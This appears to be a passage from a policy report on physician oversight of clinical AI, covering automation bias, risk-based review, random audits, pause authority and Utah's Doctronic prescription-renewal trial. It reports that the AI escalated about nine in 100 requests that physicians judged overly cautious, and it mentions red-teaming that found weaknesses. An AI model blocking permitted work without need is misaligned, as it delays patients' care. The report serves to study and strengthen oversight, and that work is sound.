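Reporting quality measures takes substantial staff time and money. Casalino and colleagues (2016) estimated that physicians and their staff in four common specialties spent 15 hours per physician each week on quality measures, at a cost of about $40,000 per physician a year. Saraswathula and colleagues (2023) found that Johns Hopkins Hospital reported 162 measures in 2018 and spent more than 108,000 staff hours on them. Measures taken from insurance claims cost about $37,600 each because staff had to check and correct the codes, while those drawn automatically from electronic records cost about $1,900 each.

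Barr (2026) warns in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* that data and reporting requirements may overwhelm clinicians if digital measurement advances faster than their organisations can adapt. The American Academy of Family Physicians made a related complaint to HHS about programmes that require data but do little to change care. It suggested that AI could reduce the work of reporting useful measures, and did not reject measurement itself.

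More measures also produce more false alarms. If each of five balancing measures has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a good organisation, and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

So an organisation that treats its patients well would have to explain itself about once every four years.

The objection is strongest against measures that require a new form for every patient. It is much weaker against exceptions, which a physician records only when departing from the target. Balancing measures drawn from insurance claims require no new form. CMS could also drop a measure for each one it adds. Payers could save more work by using the same definitions, and the Bipartisan Policy Center has asked for quality reporting requirements to match across payers.

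CMS could start with the new sets of MIPS measures for diabetes and high blood pressure that it approved in November 2026, adding hypoglycaemia to the first and fainting to the second. Clinicians would have two more results to watch, but the total burden need not rise if CMS also removed two measures of completed paperwork.

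## Designing physician review that works

A physician who spends two minutes on each of 200 AI outputs a day needs 6 hours and 40 minutes, which leaves almost no time to see patients. If the clinic sets aside one hour instead, the physician has 18 seconds per output, which is enough time to sign a proposal but not to read the patient's record.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that covering clinicians in primary care often already work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review of recent tests or changes in the patient's condition.

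### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Extra time doesn't entirely solve the problem, because people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms as a separate set, where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

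A physician who reviews 200 outputs from an AI with a 2% error rate will encounter about four errors. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, there will be about one, and the physician may well be less likely to notice it.

Airports test screeners by projecting fake weapons into the scans of real bags and telling the screeners afterwards whether they caught them. A clinic could similarly plant five wrong AI proposals a month and block them from reaching the pharmacy. If physicians caught eight of 20 over four months, the clinic would know that its review was weak, which it could not learn from an override rate. No published trial seems to have tested this with physicians who review AI output.

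### Sorting outputs by independence and harm

Physicians' time is better used if someone decides in advance which outputs need their review. The Food and Drug Administration's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices sorts software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale of independence that runs from information that doesn't direct any action, to information that does, to supervised action, to full autonomy. A health risk score would be near the bottom and prescribing a drug near the top, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Software that patients use directly may need stronger controls, because patients are less likely than clinicians to recognise a mistake.

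A clinic could turn the same two questions into rules for review. The rules below are an illustration, not the agency's:

| What the software does | A mistake would do little harm | A mistake could do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Audit a random sample | A clinician checks it before relying on it |
| Recommends an action | The physician decides with the recommendation in view | The physician records a judgement before seeing the recommendation |
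| Acts under supervision | It acts at once, and a physician audits a sample | It waits for a physician's approval |
| Acts alone | It acts at once, with a larger audit | Do not use it unless trials without review support it |

The agency's paper sorts device functions, but a clinic also has to sort patients by risk. A higher dose of a blood pressure drug is a modest risk for a healthy man of 55 and a serious one for the 78-year-old woman who fell. A clinic could require a physician's approval for anyone who reports a fall or dizziness, provided the software reads the messages in which patients report them.

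Sorting helps only if it puts enough of the errors in front of the physician. Suppose that an 18-second look catches 20% of errors and a two-minute review catches 70%. If a day's 200 outputs contain four errors, skimming all 200 takes an hour and catches 0.8 errors on average. In the same hour, the physician could give 30 outputs a two-minute review. If those 30 contain three of the four errors, the physician catches 2.1 on average. But if the clinic's selection is no better than random, the 30 contain an average of 0.6 errors, and the physician catches only 0.4. Sorting beats skimming here if the selected 15% of outputs contain at least 29% of the errors. That threshold is fairly low, but a clinic can confirm that its sorting meets it only by auditing some of the outputs that nobody would otherwise read.

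Innolitics points out that the discussion paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions the agency wants comments on, including some about AI agents, which can carry out several steps by themselves. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. If it does, clinics would have to find more of the errors themselves.

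The best clinical evidence for sorting cases by risk comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to one in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. With the software, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal procedure. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. The trial supports giving riskier cases more attention, but it doesn't show that the rest can go unread, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

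Omitting physician review can help with some narrow tasks. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, all of those offered the AI examination had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given a referral.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

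Software can also use an AI's confidence score to decide whether to rely on the AI or on a clinician for each case. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built such a system and tested it on stored British mammograms. It produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two-reader procedure without missing more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' reading by two-thirds. The test was a simulation, so it did not affect any patient's care.

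The method works only if the software is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If it never receives the woman's message about her fall, its confidence won't drop. A pharmacist or nurse who can send any case to a physician would catch some of the cases in which the software is confident but wrong.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

The software can hide the AI's proposal until the physician has chosen what to do, so that the proposal doesn't influence the choice. The physician sees the patient's readings, medicines and messages, and chooses to raise the dose, lower it, leave it unchanged or call the patient. If the AI's proposal differs from that choice, the physician looks again or asks a colleague.

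Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer first therefore seems to make people more stubborn as well as more independent. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI helped physicians in either order, so the order may matter less than its supporters hope.

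Judging first seems most useful where the physician may know something that the AI doesn't and where a mistake would be serious. It has another advantage for the clinic, which gets a record of what the physician would have done alone. By comparing that record with the final decision and with a later judgement of the case, the clinic can count both the errors that the AI prevented and those it caused. (A recorded first reading may also help in court, as the experiments with mock jurors suggested.)

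### Random audits

Sorting leaves most outputs unread, so somebody should check a random sample of them. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the chance that a sample of 150 includes at least one error is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 95%

An audit finds an error only if the reviewer recognises it. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they read, the chance of finding one falls to 78%, and the clinic must review about 300 cases to get back to 95%. An audit should therefore be slower and better informed than routine review, perhaps with a call to the patient. It should also include patients for whom the software proposed nothing.

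Finding an error doesn't tell the clinic much about the error rate. Three errors among 150 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 5.7%. If one output in 1,000 contains a fatal mistake, a sample of 150 has only a 14% chance of including one. The clinic can use random audits to notice when ordinary errors have become common, but it needs rules that block rare and dangerous errors.

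The methods can fit into one hour a day. A physician could spend 40 minutes on the ten outputs with the most potential for harm, judging each case before seeing the AI's proposal, 14 minutes on seven random outputs, and six minutes on complaints and overrides. Seven random cases each working day add up to about 150 a month. No physician would read the other 183 daily outputs, which is acceptable only if the clinic has prevented the software from doing anything in those cases that could cause serious harm.

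### How Utah staged its trial

Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals combines several of these methods. The state and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the rules. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software compares this information with Surescripts, a national source of prescription records, and the patient answers its questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The software then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

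| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has made it |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

In every phase, the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician. The software must also escalate a case on its own if it finds conflicting information, signs of a complication, or more complexity than its limits allow.

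The agreement names the measures the state will consider before each change of phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum score for any of them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it can advance to the next phase. This discretion lets the state continue full review for as long as it has doubts, and in August 2026 the trial was still in its first phase. But without a threshold set in advance, the state could also accept whatever level of agreement it got.

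According to some public accounts, including one that Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz gave Fortune (2026), the second phase involves reviewing a 10% sample instead of every decision. If 1% of the next 1,000 decisions are wrong, a full review would cover all ten errors, whereas a 10% sample would probably include only one.

### What the Utah results can support

Doctronic cites 97% agreement between physicians and the AI in the first five months, but that figure counts every renewal that at least one of two physicians approved. The first physician approved 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved. If a second physician had also questioned 9% of the approved renewals, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the renewals that the AI recommended.

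The AI escalated the other 28% of requests. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and called the rest, about nine per 100 requests, overly cautious. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can tune the system to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but the AI could also approve some of the 19 requests per 100 that physicians thought it was right to escalate.

Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging, but the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a fall, they couldn't know about it. The agreement governing the program also doesn't require physicians to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, so automation bias may have increased how often they agreed with it.

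After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its own analysis, Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to make the system fail found weaknesses, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and it has since started an independent evaluation.

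### Objections to the trial and the state's response

The state refused the medical board's request to suspend the trial, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. That reason addresses the concern about the first phase but not about what comes after it. The American College of Physicians (2026) opposes letting the AI renew prescriptions by itself until independent evidence shows that this is safe, effective and fair. It wants evaluators to check whether the AI misses important clinical problems, because agreement with physicians doesn't show that it finds them.

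Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, told Perrone that the list of drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Another problem, similar to Frank's, is that the physician who first prescribed the drug gets no alert about the renewal, and Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The physician could still find the renewal in Surescripts.

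Supporters reply that running out of medicine also harms patients. The state's AI office cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, which promotes laws to license medical AI, told Perrone that the opposition mainly reflects health workers' economic fears. Some of it may, but that doesn't make the concern about ulcers any less valid.

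In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed stricter rules for the riskier drugs:

- Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and others of its class.
- For certain blood thinners and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new medicines and planned procedures before each refill. Any worrying answer should go to a physician. The first refill should last only 30 days, and the patient should see a physician at about day 90.
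- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic used for high blood pressure, there should be a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

The office also recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video visit, and that the company record the reason when a patient declines both. It wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice.

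These proposals use physicians' time better than identical review of every drug would, since the list runs from vitamin D to blood thinners. The state says it has removed one drug and tightened its medical-record requirements, and it has about 40 proposals for further trials to evaluate. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reported that another Utah company announced in October that it had state authorisation for its own trial of "AI-powered prescriptions".

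### Who may stop the software

Utah's AI office can end the trial at any time and for any reason. Hospitals need somebody with similar power over the software they use. In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI decided to switch off Epic's sepsis model because the arrival of patients with COVID-19 had led to many false alerts (Finlayson et al., 2021).

A committee that meets monthly is too slow to oversee software that acts by itself. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for academic medical centres, warns that such systems' failures happen faster and are harder to trace than a clinician's misreading of a recommendation. A clinic could therefore let any clinician stop an action for one patient, let the physician on duty pause the software for everyone, and require the committee's agreement to restart it. The pause must also apply to the pharmacy, or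 orders already in the queue will still go out.

The authority to pause the software is easier to use when the threshold for a pause is agreed in advance. Suppose a clinic expects a 2% error rate, audits 150 cases a month, and pauses the software whenever an audit finds seven or more errors. If reviewers recognise every error, the clinic will pause needlessly in about 3% of months while the true rate is 2%, and will have an 80% chance of pausing in the first month if the rate rises to 6%. One serious injury should be enough for a pause, whatever the error count.

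Stopping useful software also does harm. If it makes 30 needed dose increases a day, a three-day pause delays 90 of them. A clinic should have staff ready to take over the most urgent cases during a pause, and the software can often keep making proposals for physicians to approve.

### Learning from overrides and keeping up skills

A clinic can learn what is wrong with its software from physicians' reasons for overriding it. Aaron and colleagues (2019) found faulty alert rules by reading the irritated comments clinicians typed when they dismissed alerts. Similarly, if 12 physicians in a month reject a higher dose because their patients are dizzy, the clinic should change what the software asks about dizziness.

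Physicians will record honest reasons only if they don't expect managers to score them on those reasons. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots since 1976 and removed their names before sharing the lessons. A clinic could similarly have someone outside the management line remove names from override records, then give the committee a mixed sample of overrides and acceptances. Reckless conduct would still go through the usual disciplinary process. The clinic should also tell physicians what it changed because of their reports, since people tend to stop reporting when nothing happens.

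Physicians also need practice without AI to keep up their skills. Casner and colleagues (2014) used a simulator to test 16 airline pilots who had flown with automation for years. The pilots' hands-on skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble with mental tasks usually left to the automation, such as tracking the aircraft's position without the map display. If medicine is similar, a physician may remain good at examining patients but get worse at working out what to do next.

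In the earlier colonoscopy example, switching off the detection software for real patients would leave about eight more patients per 100 procedures with undetected growths. A clinic could avoid this by giving each physician 50 old cases a year to judge without AI. One physician's score on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, but combining ten physicians' scores would reduce it to about 3.5 points, small enough to reveal a large general decline without grading individuals. Nobody has established how much of this practice physicians need.

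### What professional bodies and laws require

The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for AI agents in October 2026. According to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), it consists of four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for it. Its main principle is that an agent should perform clinical functions only if evidence supports it and it continues to perform well. The AMA also advises practices to monitor all their AI tools, regardless of risk. A clinic can do this and still sort by risk, auditing a few outputs from every tool and reserving prior approval for the dangerous ones.

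The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends that hospitals put named people in charge of AI, train staff, test tools locally, monitor them and report safety problems confidentially. Hospitals do not have to follow it to keep their accreditation.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about the physician's position. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which comes close to the four conditions for useful review. But the law sets no minimum time for a review. Most AI medical devices that need outside certification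 are high-risk under the act, but these duties do not apply to them yet. The duties were originally due to apply in August 2027, and the EU has been moving to postpone them to August 2028.

| Source | Legal force for medical AI | What studies have tested |
|---|---|---|
| AMA framework | None | Not the framework itself, but trials of eye and breast screening support matching AI's role to the task |
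| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary | Not the whole package, though hospitals' own monitoring has exposed faulty tools |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding once it applies | Warning physicians that AI makes mistakes did not fully protect them in the Pakistani trial, and no trial seems to have tested the whole set of duties |

Since January 2025, makers of certified health record systems have had to give users 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools they supply, including what data a tool uses and how well it performed in testing. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping this requirement as part of a plan to reduce the burden on developers. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, by contrast, argues that physicians need enough information about AI tools to make sound decisions with them.

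No published trial seems to have tested whether physicians catch more errors when they have this information. A physician with 18 seconds for each output won't read 31 entries about the software. But a committee deciding which outputs need a physician's review has to know, for example, whether the software that proposes doses reads patients' messages. A large hospital can demand the answer in its contract, but a small clinic may get it only if the law requires the developer to provide it.
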